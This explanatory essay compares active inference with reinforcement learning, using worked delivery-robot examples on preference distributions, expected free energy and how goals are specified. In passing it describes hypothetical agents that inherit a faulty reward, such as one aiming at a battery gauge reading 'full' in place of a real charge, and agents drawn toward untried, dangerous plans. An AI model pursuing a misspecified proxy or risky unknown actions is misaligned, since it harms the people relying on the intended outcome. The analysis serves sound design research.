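The converse is convincing, but it shows only that shared models are necessary for shared goals. The forum user winstonne gave a counterexample to the claim that they are sufficient: an agent and its identical clone still have to compete if their environment has only enough resources for one. Leventov replied that this was "a valid caveat" and that his post should have taken more account of game theory.

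The delivery robot example shows why the objection works. Suppose there are two identical robots and one charging dock. Both have the same table, which gives 0.9 to "I have power" and 0.1 to "I have no power". They agree on where the dock is, how it works and what will happen if either of them takes it. If the first robot takes the dock, its risk is 0.11 and the second robot's is 2.30. If the second takes it, the numbers swap. Each robot prefers to take the dock itself, and further agreement about the facts won't change that, because "I" refers to a different robot for each of them. Chess players can also agree about the rules and the board while each wants the other to lose.

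The robots would agree if both tables used "the first robot has power" instead. But then they would cooperate because somebody had decided which robot matters, not because they share a model of the world. Leventov's version of the argument has a similar gap, because he includes ethics in the model that people and AI systems are to share, and so assumes much of the agreement about goals that he wants to derive.

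Agents may understand each other well without cooperating, and the designs themselves hint at this problem. A predator may understand its prey very well, and Friston and colleagues say that a network of agents would have to avoid ending up in that relationship. Da Costa and colleagues cite simulations in which populations of agents converge on a shared model and shared preferences. But they say that this may take as long as evolution does, and that nobody has yet extended the simulations to agents that model each other's minds or learn their own preferences. Walters and colleagues build cooperation into the design instead of relying on convergence. Each car's gatekeeper averages its neighbours' risk scores with its own before deciding, so a car may slow down for the benefit of the others.

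## How does active inference differ from reinforcement learning?

A reinforcement learning agent maximises a reward, while an active inference agent tries to bring about the outcomes that its preference distribution makes probable. A short formula converts one kind of goal into the other. The two main remaining differences are that active inference has a built-in drive to gain information and usually puts the goal inside the agent's model of the world.

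### Reward maximisation as inference

Researchers in reinforcement learning have their own way of treating decisions as inference, known as control as inference. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, compare it with active inference. The agent has an ordinary model of the world plus an extra yes-or-no variable for each time step, which stands for whether the step was a success. The designer ties this variable to the reward r by definition:

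p(success | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

Rewards have to be zero or negative for this to be a probability, but a designer can ensure that by subtracting the same amount from every reward, which doesn't change which actions are best. A reward of 0 then makes success certain, −1 gives it a probability of 37%, and −2 gives it 14%. The agent assumes that every step succeeded and infers which actions it most probably took. Similarly, someone who hears that a friend caught the 5 a.m. train can infer that she set an alarm.

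This inference needs one restriction to keep the agent from favoring risky actions. Suppose one action always earns −1, while another earns 0 or −4 with equal probability, an average of −2. The probability of success is 0.37 for the first action and 0.51 for the second, so an agent that applies Bayes' rule without the restriction gives the second action a probability of 58%. It favors the risky action because assuming success leads it to believe that the risk probably paid off. The usual remedy is to let the assumption of success change the agent's beliefs about its actions but not its beliefs about how the world responds to them. The agent then compares average rewards and gives the safe action a probability of 73%.

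With this restriction, the agent maximises its average reward plus the entropy of its actions, so it acts as randomly as the rewards allow. Soft actor-critic, a popular deep reinforcement learning algorithm, uses this objective. The randomness makes the agent explore, but doesn't direct it towards actions it would learn from.

Active inference has no success variable. Instead, the designer changes the model's probabilities so that the agent expects to observe what it is supposed to bring about. Millidge and colleagues describe this as "contaminating" an accurate model with values, whereas control as inference, the reinforcement learning version, keeps the goal strictly separate from the world model. On this point the reinforcement learning version is more transparent, because anyone inspecting the agent knows its goal is in the success variable. An active inference designer can get the same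 benefit by keeping the preference table C outside the world model, as van Oostrum and colleagues do.

Other researchers have made the same comparison from the engineering side. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) starts from optimal control, the engineering theory of choosing the best actions for a system, and derives a formulation equivalent to active inference. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still classes active inference as a form of control as inference, in which preferred observations replace an explicit reward function.

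### From a reward to a preference distribution

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, give the formula for the conversion:

C(s) = exp(β × r(s)) / Z

This is the highway gatekeepers' formula with rewards in place of losses, so a larger β means a stronger preference for high rewards.

Suppose the delivery robot can end up in three places. The charging dock has a reward of 0, the wall socket −1, and the corridor, where it would be stranded, −2. The robot can take a reliable route that always ends at the dock, or an unreliable one that ends at the dock 70% of the time, at the socket 20% and in the corridor 10%. The robot can see where it is, so there is no ambiguity, and each route's expected free energy, which the robot tries to minimize, is just its risk.

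| β | C(dock) | C(socket) | C(corridor) | Score of reliable route | Score of unreliable route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 1.21 |

A reward maximiser would take the reliable route, which earns 0 on average, while the unreliable route earns −0.4. With β at 1, the robot prefers the unreliable route because its spread of outcomes almost matches the preference distribution. The two routes score equally when β is about 2, and above that the robot prefers the reliable route too.

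One can see why by substituting the formula for C into the risk:

G = −β × (average reward) − (entropy of the outcomes) + a constant

The unreliable route gives the robot 0.4β less expected reward, but its outcomes have an entropy of 0.80 nats, which counts in its favour. A pure reward maximiser would not choose this route under any reward function that ranks the dock first, because the average reward over three places cannot exceed the reward of the best one.

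The conversion also works in reverse, since ln C is a reward function. In the robot's first preference table, power had a probability of 0.5, no power 0.2 and each sign reading 0.15. With β at 1, these become rewards of −0.69, −1.61 and −1.90.

### When the two kinds of agent act alike

Da Costa and colleagues use the conversion to prove when an active inference agent maximises reward. Their standard is Bellman optimality, which means that no other way of choosing actions would earn a higher expected total from any state at any time. The theorems cover problems with a finite number of states, actions and steps, and they require three things:

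- The agent already knows how its actions change the world and which states are rewarding.
- Its inferences about hidden states are exact.
- β goes to infinity, so the preference distribution gives all its probability to the states with the highest reward.

Even then, the standard planning scheme is optimal only when the agent plans one step ahead. The agent scores fixed sequences of actions, so its plans cannot depend on what it will observe along the way.

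Suppose the robot has two moves, and all that matters is having power at the end. Plugging in at the socket takes both moves and works 80% of the time. The alternatives are "read the sign, then go east" and "read the sign, then go west", and neither works more than 50% of the time. If the preference for power is strong enough to outweigh the information term, the robot therefore goes to the socket. But a robot that read the sign and then went where it pointed would always get power.

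A newer scheme, sophisticated inference, solves this problem, and the researchers prove that it is optimal over any finite number of steps. The agent first works out what it would do at the last decision in each situation it might face, then uses those answers to make the decision before it. In the limit this is the same as backward induction, which Ernst Zermelo developed in 1913 to analyse chess. Da Costa and colleagues expect sophisticated inference to do far better than the standard scheme on most tasks that involve reward. They add that practical versions only approximate the inferences, so how much reward an agent earns depends on how accurate the approximations are.

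In the example with two moves, a robot that plans this way reads the sign even if its only goal is power, because its plan includes using what it learns. An agent can therefore seek useful information without a separate term for information gain, provided it plans far enough ahead and accounts for the information it will have later. Such planning takes a lot of computation, which is one reason designers add a bonus for exploring.

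As β grows toward the limit, reward outweighs everything else, and entropy and information gain affect only the choice between plans that earn the same reward. The theorems therefore show only that the frameworks agree where the distinctive part of expected free energy has almost no influence.

### Does minimising free energy imply curiosity?

At ordinary values of β, information gain affects what an active inference agent chooses. Proponents regard this as a major advantage because, they say, curiosity follows from the theory, while reinforcement learning researchers have to add it by hand.

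*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) sets out the usual argument that an agent must choose policies that minimise expected free energy. According to the free energy principle, everything about an agent, including how it chooses policies, changes to minimise free energy. An agent that did not expect its policies to minimise future free energy would choose ones that failed to, which would contradict the principle. Because the agent does not yet know its future observations, it has to minimise the free energy it expects. This last step is weak because more than one quantity could be "the free energy it expects".

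To find the most natural candidate, the researchers start with variational free energy, which compares the agent's beliefs after an observation with its generative model. They keep the same terms, make them depend on the policy, and average over the observations the agent predicts. They call the result the free energy of the future. With p̃ for the model with preferences built in, it differs from expected free energy in one place:

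Free energy of the future = E[ln q(s | o, π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

Expected free energy = E[ln q(s | π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

The free energy of the future uses the agent's beliefs after the observation, and expected free energy uses its beliefs before it. The average difference between these two belief terms is the information gain, so expected free energy equals the free energy of the future minus information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the drive to explore is present "by construction" and does not come from extending free energy into the future.

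They also say that the free energy of the future actively discourages exploration. That depends on how the designer builds in the preferences. If the preferences change the link between states and observations, information gain appears as a penalty, like the complexity term in perception. If they apply directly to observations, as in the robot's table, and the agent's inferences are exact, the free energy of the future reduces to −E[ln C(o)], which neither rewards nor penalizes information gain in itself.

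A second problem is that expected free energy can fall below the agent's expected surprise under its preferences. The free energy of the future can never do this, just as variational free energy can never fall below surprise. Expected free energy usually does once the agent's inferences are good, because it subtracts information gain. An agent can therefore lower its expected free energy by learning something, without making any preferred outcome more likely.

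The paper's appendix examines attempts to derive expected free energy from expected surprise, and each needs an assumption that undermines it. One assumes that observations are independent of hidden states, which would mean the agent could learn nothing about those states from observing. Another assumes that observations don't change the agent's beliefs, which makes the information gain zero and so removes the term the derivation was meant to explain.

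Another defence of expected free energy derives it from the physics of systems that settle into a steady state, as a special case of a quantity called the Gibbs free energy. Millidge and colleagues respond that this leaves unexplained why an agent should minimise the Gibbs free energy. Da Costa and colleagues emphasise that expected free energy unifies expected utility and a standard measure of how informative an experiment will be. On their account, directed exploration emerges from the interaction of risk and ambiguity, without an added bonus. This is a good reason to find the formula useful, but it does not show that the free energy principle requires it.

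One could also argue that the information term does little harm, since it shrinks as the agent learns, and by then the agent may have found better ways to get what it prefers. Millidge and colleagues accept this, but note that reinforcement learning researchers justify exploration bonuses in the same way.

In a more recent account, Torresan and colleagues treat the matter as a choice. They describe defining the agent's prior beliefs about policies in terms of expected free energy as "one of the key moves of active inference". Minimising variational free energy then leads the agent to favour policies with a low expected free energy. This is mathematically sound because a designer can choose any prior, including one without an information term. Millidge and colleagues leave open which quantity the principle requires, if any, and say that the answer may differ for models in continuous time.

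### Aiming for the peak or matching the distribution

Millidge later looked for a principle that would produce an information term without an extra assumption. In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) find such a principle in the difference between two ways of using a desired distribution, C(o). An agent with an evidence objective makes desired observations as probable as possible by maximising E[ln C(o)]. An agent with a divergence objective matches its predicted observations to that distribution by minimising KL[q(o | π) ‖ C(o)].

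In one simulation, the desired distribution had two peaks, a broad one centred on 1 and a narrower one centred on 4. A predicted distribution optimised for the evidence objective collapsed into a sharp spike at the desired distribution's highest point, while one optimised for the divergence objective reproduced both peaks almost exactly.

Only the divergence objective rewards exploration. The divergence is the risk term of expected free energy, −E[ln C(o)] − H[q(o | π)], so an agent that minimises it maximises expected log preference plus the entropy of its future observations. That entropy is the sum of ambiguity and information gain, so an agent that seeks varied observations also seeks informative ones. The evidence objective has no entropy term, so it rewards neither variety nor information gain.

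The delivery robot shows the difference. In its second preference table, power had a probability of 0.3, no power 0.2 and each sign reading 0.25. These are the scores when the robot has only one move, and lower is again better:

| Objective | Socket | Sign | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: −E[ln C(o)] | 1.29 | 1.39 | Socket |
| Divergence: risk | 0.79 | 0.69 | Sign |
| Expected free energy: risk + ambiguity | 1.29 | 0.69 | Sign |

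The evidence objective makes the robot choose the socket, since power is its most preferred outcome. The divergence objective improves both scores by the entropy of the observations, which is 0.50 for the socket and 0.69 for the sign. The socket's information gain is zero, so its entropy is all noise. A divergence objective therefore rewards noise as well as information. Expected free energy also penalizes ambiguity, which cancels the reward for noise and leaves only the reward for information.

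Matching a distribution can also reduce the agent's reward. Suppose one lever gives a reward 90% of the time and another 10%. The best strategy is always to pull the first, but people often pull the second about 10% of the time, a habit psychologists call probability matching. Millidge and colleagues show that a divergence objective can produce this habit, which lowers the win rate from 90% to 82%. They suggest that the extra exploration may make up for such losses in more complicated or changing environments.

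The two objectives become the same if the desired distribution has a single very sharp peak, as it does in Da Costa and colleagues' theorems. The distinction between the objectives also doesn't match the boundary between the two fields. Control as inference uses an evidence objective, but KL control, an older method from control engineering, uses a divergence objective over states the agent can see.

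Developers of language models already use a kind of distribution matching. When they train a model on human feedback, they usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to some weight α times the divergence between the trained model and the original. The best possible result gives each response x this probability:

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(r(x) / α)

Here p₀ is the original model. If it gives a certain response 1% of the time, that response earns 3 points more than any other, and α is 1, the trained model should give that response about 17% of the time. Without a penalty, it should give it every time. A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, an Alignment Forum post, notes that the penalty lets us view the feedback as extracting a conditioned distribution from a predictor. This is control as inference again, with the original model as the prior and the reward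 as evidence of success. The matching applies to the model's responses rather than its observations, so it does not make the model seek information.

### What the remaining differences are worth

Millidge began his doctorate hoping that active inference would improve on reinforcement learning. By 2024 he had concluded that the two are nearly equivalent, that researchers can use algorithms from one in the other, and that active inference offers little practical advantage. His attempts to scale it with neural networks had produced results similar to those of deep reinforcement learning. He found the distinction between evidence and divergence objectives illuminating, but doubted that it gives engineers much more than they could get by adding an exploration bonus to a reward.

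Expected free energy is minus the sum of expected log preference (ln C) and information gain, so a reinforcement learning designer can copy it by using ln C as the reward and information gain as a bonus. Each nat of information counts the same as one unit of log preference, but the designer still sets the size of the bonus relative to the reward through β, which determines how many units of log preference a given reward is worth.

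An explicit model of the world is also not unique to active inference, because model-based reinforcement learning agents learn one and plan with it. Da Costa and colleagues point out that every active inference agent has such a model, while many reinforcement learning agents are "model-free", meaning they learn which actions bring reward without predicting what those actions will do. Active inference has an advantage over these model-free agents for anyone who wants to inspect an agent's beliefs.

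Millidge still sees uses for the probabilistic view in alignment. He traces many of the feared failures to agents that are too certain about what they are supposed to want, and thinks well-calibrated uncertainty would help to prevent them. He also thinks a divergence objective is a natural way to describe agents that optimise less aggressively, and that Bayesian inference could help to combine the preferences of many people. None of these ideas requires expected free energy, and researchers could pursue all of them within reinforcement learning. (Whether matching a distribution does prevent extreme behaviour is a separate question.)

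If the frameworks are so close, a preference distribution is hard to write for the same reasons a reward function is. Suppose a designer rewards the delivery robot when its battery gauge reads "full", although what matters is the battery's actual charge. The conversion then gives the "full" reading a high probability, so the preference table contains the same mistake. Torresan and colleagues report that researchers who put active inference agents into standard reinforcement learning environments commonly add the reward signal to the agent's observations and make it the preferred one. Those agents directly inherit any fault in the reward.

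In one respect, a preference distribution is harder to specify than a reward function. Doubling every reward doesn't change how a pure reward maximiser ranks its options. For an active inference agent, it has the same effect as doubling β, which can change the ranking. The robot that took the unreliable route when β was 1 takes the reliable one when β is 5. The designer therefore has to decide how strongly the agent should prefer each outcome, as well as which outcomes are better.

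## How are an agent's preferences specified, and what does the choice change?

In practice, a designer writes the numbers in a preference distribution by hand, copies them from an environment's reward, or has the agent learn them from its own experience or from an expert's demonstrations. Only writing them by hand makes it obvious that the person who builds the agent also chooses its goal.

### Writing preferences by hand

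The simplest way to specify an agent's preferences is to list the preferred outcomes. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* points out that preferences over observations are convenient because the designer only needs an image of the desired state, such as a photograph of a tidy room. But researchers have rarely used them for agents that see through cameras, since images are hard to match. A photograph of the same tidy room at dusk would differ in almost every pixel.

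The designer can instead state preferences over hidden states. If a neural network learned those states, nobody knows in advance which one represents "tidy", so the designer shows the agent the photograph, lets it infer a state, and makes that state the preferred one. Robotics researchers have done this, but it makes the preferences harder to inspect. A reader would find a list of numbers from inside the network, and would have to trust that they represent what the designer means by "tidy".

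For simple physical tasks, designers often specify preferences as a bell curve centred on the goal and apply it at every time step. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, call this a global preference. They explain that it suits the mountain-car problem badly because the car has to back away from the goal before it can climb the hill, and the bell curve penalises every step in that direction. The designer has correctly specified where the car should end up, but the agent has no preference about the route, and such a preference is hard to write without already knowing the solution.

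### Treating reward as an observation

Instead of writing preferences themselves, many researchers borrow a goal from a reinforcement learning environment. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) treats reward as a separate kind of observation, so the agent observes both its surroundings and how much reward it receives. The preference distribution then covers the reward.

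Suppose the delivery robot's environment gives a reward of 1 when the robot has power and 0 when it doesn't, and the designer's preference table assigns a probability of 0.99 to a reward of 1. The table is now very short, but it contains nothing about power. A robot rewarded for blocking doorways would have an identical table. To find out what either robot is trying to do, an inspector would have to read the program that issues the reward, which is outside the agent.

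This method also gives up one advantage of a preference distribution. Tschantz and colleagues point out that a distribution can express goals where more is not always better. A designer who wants a room at 20 °C can put the peak at 20 and let the probability fall on both sides. If a table simply gives the highest reward the highest preference, whoever writes the reward function has to specify that target instead.

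*Active inference: demystified and compared* (2019) tested an active inference agent against a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, which also keeps probabilistic beliefs about its world. When the reward function defined the preferences, the two behaved almost identically, and both learned to solve the task as soon as the goal carried a positive reward. Whoever wrote the reward function had chosen the goal for both agents. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* adds that defining preferences through rewards works well only in well-engineered environments, because rewards do not occur naturally and are difficult to define.

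### Learning preferences from experience

In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) had agents learn their own preferences instead of giving them an outside goal. Their mechanism, Pepper, uses the same kind of counting that agents use to learn how the world works. The agent starts out preferring every state equally. After each episode, it adds to the counts of the states it visited and scales the updated counts to sum to one, which gives its preferences for the next episode.

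The agent therefore comes to prefer whatever it often encounters. Suppose the delivery robot starts with one count each for the charging dock, the wall socket and the corridor, where it would be stranded. It then spends eight steps in the corridor and one at each of the other places. Its preference for the corridor rises from 0.33 to 0.69, so it now prefers being stranded there to reaching the dock or the socket.

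Sajid and colleagues let their agents explore and learn a model of the world, then froze the model so that any later change in behaviour had to come from the preferences. One test used FrozenLake, a game on a grid of ice with holes and a goal, with the reward removed. On a map that never changed, the agents settled into a small area and became more and more certain that they preferred it. They explored most when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they went back to their habits and headed straight for one of two favourite places, whatever the rest of the map looked like.

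The other test took place in a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles, which the researchers rearranged from time to time. The agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls, and an agent that started next to a wall stayed there. Sajid and colleagues attribute this partly to how quickly the agents built up counts for grey walls and to the small number of situations the room offered.

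The researchers chose a room and a learning rule, and the agent developed a preference for grey walls that nobody had set as a goal. They acknowledge that removing the reward also removes the designer's only clear way to tell the agent what to do. They therefore advise against using Pepper where people need control over an agent's behaviour, such as in autonomous vehicles. A vehicle would need precise preferences established under supervision. An inspector could still read a Pepper agent's counts to see what it prefers, but only after it has learned that preference.

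### Learning preferences from experts

Shin and colleagues learned the missing preferences about the route from expert runs. They trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations from those runs to predict what the expert would observe next, and used that prediction as the agent's preference distribution. Because this distribution depends on the current situation, it can favour backing up at the start and climbing later.

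The method was tested on three standard control tasks. On the mountain car task, agents with learned preferences did well, while agents with a handwritten bell-curve preference learned very little. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the bell curve worked but took longer. On the third task, swinging up a two-part pendulum, no handwritten preference was tested because it was unclear what it should be.

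Shin and colleagues also compared their agent with two established ways of learning from experts. It did better than an algorithm that infers a reward function from the expert's behaviour. But behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, did about as well as their agent on the mountain car task and better on the pole task. The information term made little difference. They describe the practical value of their method as limited so far, since the tasks were simple and training was unstable.

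The experts were programs from a public collection, trained by reinforcement learning, so the agent got its goal indirectly. Somebody wrote a reward function, a program learned to maximise it, and the active inference agent learned to prefer what the program observed. With human experts, the goals would come from people, along with their habits and mistakes. The network also cannot distinguish what an expert was aiming for from what merely happened to it. If the expert's car usually gets stuck briefly in the valley, getting stuck there becomes a preferred observation. The same problem arises with the commuter who expects a late train without wanting one.

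Recent work on robots needs far fewer demonstrations. Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret*, give a simulated robot five episodes of expert behaviour. The robot then adds its own successful attempts to the examples. Its network learns preferences only from runs that succeeded, and it keeps several preferred trajectories because there is often more than one good way to reach a goal. To evaluate an imagined future, the robot uses this score:

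score = r − (r_pref − r) + a small bonus for uncertainty

Here r is the reward the robot predicts for its own behaviour, and r_pref is the reward it predicts for the preferred trajectory. The researchers call the difference "preference regret". If the robot expects a reward of 0.6 and the preferred trajectory would earn 0.9, the regret is 0.3, and the score before the bonus is also 0.3. Both rewards are predictions of a signal from the environment, and something outside the robot has to decide which runs count as successes. The learned preferences help the robot find the goal, which is still defined by the reward.

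### An agent that learns from scratch

*Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts with no model and learns goal-directed behaviour purely from observations. The agent plays a small arcade game in which a paddle keeps a ball in the air, the ball knocks out rows of targets, and bombs occasionally fall.

The agent first watches 10,000 frames of random play and learns which observations vary together. It then sees short games that each contain at least one reward. After each game, it keeps only the states within 32 steps before or after a goal, and discards any transition into a state that brings punishment. In the reported example, the agent needed about 170 games to collect 64 goal states that it could reach from one another. It then chose its own moves by working backwards from the nearest goal, and played perfectly from the first game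 in which it did so.

In this procedure, a goal is any state that produces a reward signal. The agent has 111 observation channels, of which 108 are pixels and the other three report reward, punishment and the position of the paddle. The agent learned from scratch how the game works and how to win it, but the researchers defined winning by programming the game to send a reward when the ball hits a central target. Hitting a target at the side clears the row just as well but earns nothing, so the agent could not have worked out from the pixels alone which hits mattered. Friston and colleagues acknowledge among the paper's limitations that the method assumes some observations are rewarding and others costly. They regard this as a property of the kind of agent they are interested in.

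The separate punishment channel is useful for safety. In this agent, a reward marks a destination, while a punishment marks a place that the agent must never enter, so no amount of reward can make up for going there. A reward function that adds everything into one number would let a large enough reward outweigh a punishment. However, the agent rules a state out only after it has seen the punishment, and only if the designer thought to punish that state.

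The reward channel also shaped what the agent knew. The game allows 258,552 transitions between states, and expert play needs about 0.4% of them. The agent kept only the transitions on the way to or from a goal. Friston and colleagues liken this to learning to ride a bicycle without learning all the ways to fall off. Learning this way is efficient, but it leaves the agent knowing little about the rest of its world.

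### Four ways to describe the same goal

In a December 2025 study, Torresan and colleagues directly measured this effect of preferences on knowledge. They gave all the agents the same task and varied only how they specified the goal. Each agent started in the top left corner of a 3 by 3 grid without obstacles and had to reach the bottom right. It could always see which tile it was on, but had to learn what its four actions did.

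An episode had five time steps, which left room for four moves, so there were 4⁴ = 256 possible plans. Six of them succeed, namely those with two moves down and two to the right, in any order. The researchers varied two features of the preferences:

- Hard preferences put nearly all the probability on one tile. Soft preferences spread it over several, with more for tiles closer to the target.
- Some agents had intermediate goals, meaning a different preference distribution for each time step that traced a path to the corner. Others had one distribution, centred on the corner, for the whole episode.

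There were 10 agents of each of the four types, and each went through 200 episodes.

| Preferences | How often the agents reached the corner |
|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All 10 agents in every episode from the 8th onwards |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | Took longer to learn, and fell below 100% in several episodes even after the 17th |
| Soft, final goal only | At least 60% of agents in most episodes, with a sharp drop around the 50th |
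| Hard, final goal only | Similar, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer successes overall |

The agents with only a final goal spent 15% of their time in the corner with soft preferences and 14.2% with hard preferences. The most they could have spent there was 20%, because the corner is four moves away and an agent can be there for at most one of the five time steps.

The agents with intermediate goals succeeded by finding one path that worked and sticking to it, so they learned little about what their actions did elsewhere in the grid. The agents with only a final goal made more mistakes but discovered all six paths. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a path, but did not test this.

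Soft intermediate goals caused a less obvious problem by making good plans hard to tell from bad ones. Moves in this grid always work, so an agent that knows the grid can predict exactly which tile it will be on. Such a prediction cannot match a preference spread over several tiles, so every plan had a risk of between 2 and 4 nats. The agents still usually succeeded because they chose each action by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that began with it, and the good plans' combined probability was high enough.

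### When an unfamiliar plan looks safe

The most important finding for safety is that, at some points, the agents with only a final goal gave certain failing plans a better score than the plans that worked. They had rarely tried these failing plans and were unsure where they led.

This happens because of how the risk term treats uncertain predictions. Suppose the delivery robot can be in four places, and its preferences are 0.97 for the dock and 0.01 for each of the other three.

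| What the robot predicts | Probabilities (dock first) | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| It will almost certainly be at the dock | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 |
| It has no idea where it will be | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.08 |
| It will almost certainly be somewhere else | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 4.39 |

A robot with no idea where it will end up scores 2.32 nats better than one that is sure it will end up in a wrong place. Of that difference, 1.10 nats are reasonable, because the uncertain robot has a one in four chance of reaching the dock. It gets the other 1.22 for the uncertainty itself, because a spread-out prediction is closer to any peaked preference than a peak in the wrong place is.

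An untried plan can even score better than a plan that the robot knows will work. Suppose the four places are rooms in a row, with the robot at one end and the dock at the other. The known route takes three moves, and the robot is certain to be in the wrong room after each of the first two. If the same preferences apply at every step, the route's risk is 4.39 + 4.39 + 0, or about 8.8. An untried three-move plan whose outcomes the robot can't predict at all has a risk of 3 × 2.08, or about 6.2. If only risk counted, the softmax rule would make the untried plan about 13 times as probable as the known route.

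Hard intermediate goals remove the problem. The robot then prefers the second room at the first step, the third room at the second step and the dock at the last step, so the known route has zero risk throughout and no other plan can do better. This fits the experiment, in which only the agents with hard intermediate goals clearly identified a successful plan as the best.

Several things limited the harm for the other agents. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) explains one of them, an unusual feature of the agents' design. The agents do not know which actions they have taken and have to infer them from what they observe. They therefore judge each plan by its variational free energy as well as its expected free energy. Uncertainty about where a plan leads raises its variational free energy, which partly offsets the low risk. An agent that scores plans by expected free energy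 alone, like the delivery robot, lacks this offset.

Adding up plans that share an action also helped, because a few overrated plans usually could not outweigh all the others. But in individual agents, the probability of a wrong action rose and fell in cycles, and sometimes rose just enough for the agent to take that action. When the agent tried a bad plan, it also learned where the plan led, and the scores of some of these plans got worse towards the end of the experiment. Torresan and colleagues therefore describe the effect as an additional, hidden drive to explore, on top of the terms that reward information gain.

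They also suggest that softer preferences can limit the problem. The evidence is thin, since the soft agents did only marginally better, and the claim does not hold in general. If the robot's preferences are 0.4 for the dock and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the other three rooms, the known route has a risk of about 3.3 and the untried plan about 0.4. Softening the preferences also brings them closer to the untried plan's flat prediction, so that plan has the lower risk by a slightly larger margin than before.

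In the grid, a bad plan wasted one episode. A delivery robot that has never driven down a staircase is also unsure where the stairs lead, but the robot might not get a second attempt. Its uncertainty makes driving down them more attractive, even though proponents expect agents that represent their own uncertainty to be cautious. The designer could prevent this by giving the robot a good model of stairs in advance, but would have to anticipate the danger.

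The experiment was very small, with nine tiles, no obstacles and no chance events. It used 10 agents of each type, so a single agent changes the success rate by 10 percentage points. Torresan and colleagues tested only handwritten preferences over states, leaving preferences over observations, borrowed rewards and learned preferences to future work. The arithmetic behind the unfamiliar-plan effect does not depend on grid size, but how often the effect would change a larger agent's behavior is unknown.

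### Designing preferences is designing a reward

Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution is effectively designing a reward function. The choices they tested have counterparts in reinforcement learning. A hard preference is like a sparse reward, which the agent receives only at the goal, and a soft preference is like a dense reward, which also gives it credit for getting close. Intermediate goals correspond to reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress. They think how well the agent uses the signal may matter more than whether people call it a reward or a preference. They also hold that minimising free energy does not produce goals by itself, a claim others dispute.

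They still think the framework can make the design more transparent. It encourages designers to ask first what the agent can do and how it interacts with its environment, and then to write the intended behaviour into the preference distribution. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* helps by keeping the preference distribution separate from the generative model, as van Oostrum and colleagues do.

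The researchers' diagnosis of their agents' errors is a better argument for transparency than anything they say about it. When the agents overrated bad plans, the researchers could split each plan's score into its parts, see that the risk had fallen, and trace this to uncertain predictions. Reading the preferences would not have been enough, because they pointed to the correct corner. The researchers also needed to examine the agents' beliefs about where each plan led, which was easy in a world with nine tiles.

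## Does the free energy principle say what an agent wants?

Torresan and colleagues hold that somebody has to give an active inference agent its goals. On a stronger reading of the free energy principle, any system that persists already has preferences without anyone supplying them, and an observer can find them by recording how often the system occupies each state.

### Reading preferences from behaviour

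Over a long period, the share of time that a persisting system spends in each state x settles into a fixed distribution, p*(x). Physicists can then write the system's average motion in terms of that distribution:

average motion at x = (Γ − Q) ∇ ln p*(x)

Here ∇ gives the direction in which ln p* rises fastest, Γ is the strength of the random disturbances, and Q describes circulation among equally probable states, like a planet in orbit. The formula takes this simple form when Γ and Q are the same everywhere. The Γ part carries the system towards more probable states, offsetting the disturbances. Since −ln p* is surprise, the system looks as though it is trying to reduce surprise. The last step is to treat p* as the preference distribution, so the system counts as preferring whatever states it is often in.

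This works well for body temperature, which shivering or sweating corrects when it drifts, but less well for the delivery robot. Suppose an observer records the robot for a month and finds it spends 70% of its time driving along corridors, 29% at the charging dock and 1% handing over parcels. Driving then has a surprise of 0.36 nats and handing over a parcel has 4.6, so the robot counts as strongly preferring corridors to deliveries. The observer could record something else, such as the number of parcels delivered each day, but choosing that variable requires knowing what the robot is for.

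Frequencies also depend on both a system's goals and the obstacles it meets. A robot that spends most nights stuck behind a fire door would count as preferring to be there. The length of the recording matters too, because an animal recorded for long enough would be dead for most of that time and so would count as preferring death.

### Where does the agent end?

An observer who wants to read off a system's preferences first has to decide what belongs to the system. The free energy principle draws the line with a Markov blanket, a term that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for networks of related variables. A variable's blanket is a set of other variables that, once known, make everything else irrelevant to predicting it. Friston's version divides the world into internal states μ, external states η and the blanket b between them:

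p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b)

Someone who knows the state of the blanket can therefore learn nothing more about the outside by examining the inside. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. For the robot, these might be its camera readings and wheel commands. Each blanket state corresponds to an average internal state and a distribution over external states. Proponents pair the two and interpret the average internal state as a belief about the outside.

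*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) argues that the field has confused two kinds of blanket. A "Pearl blanket" is part of a scientist's model and helps simplify calculations. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and showing that one exists requires philosophical premises that the mathematics does not supply. An observer could draw a blanket around the robot, around its battery, or around the robot and the lift it rides in, and this choice determines which system's preferences the observer infers.

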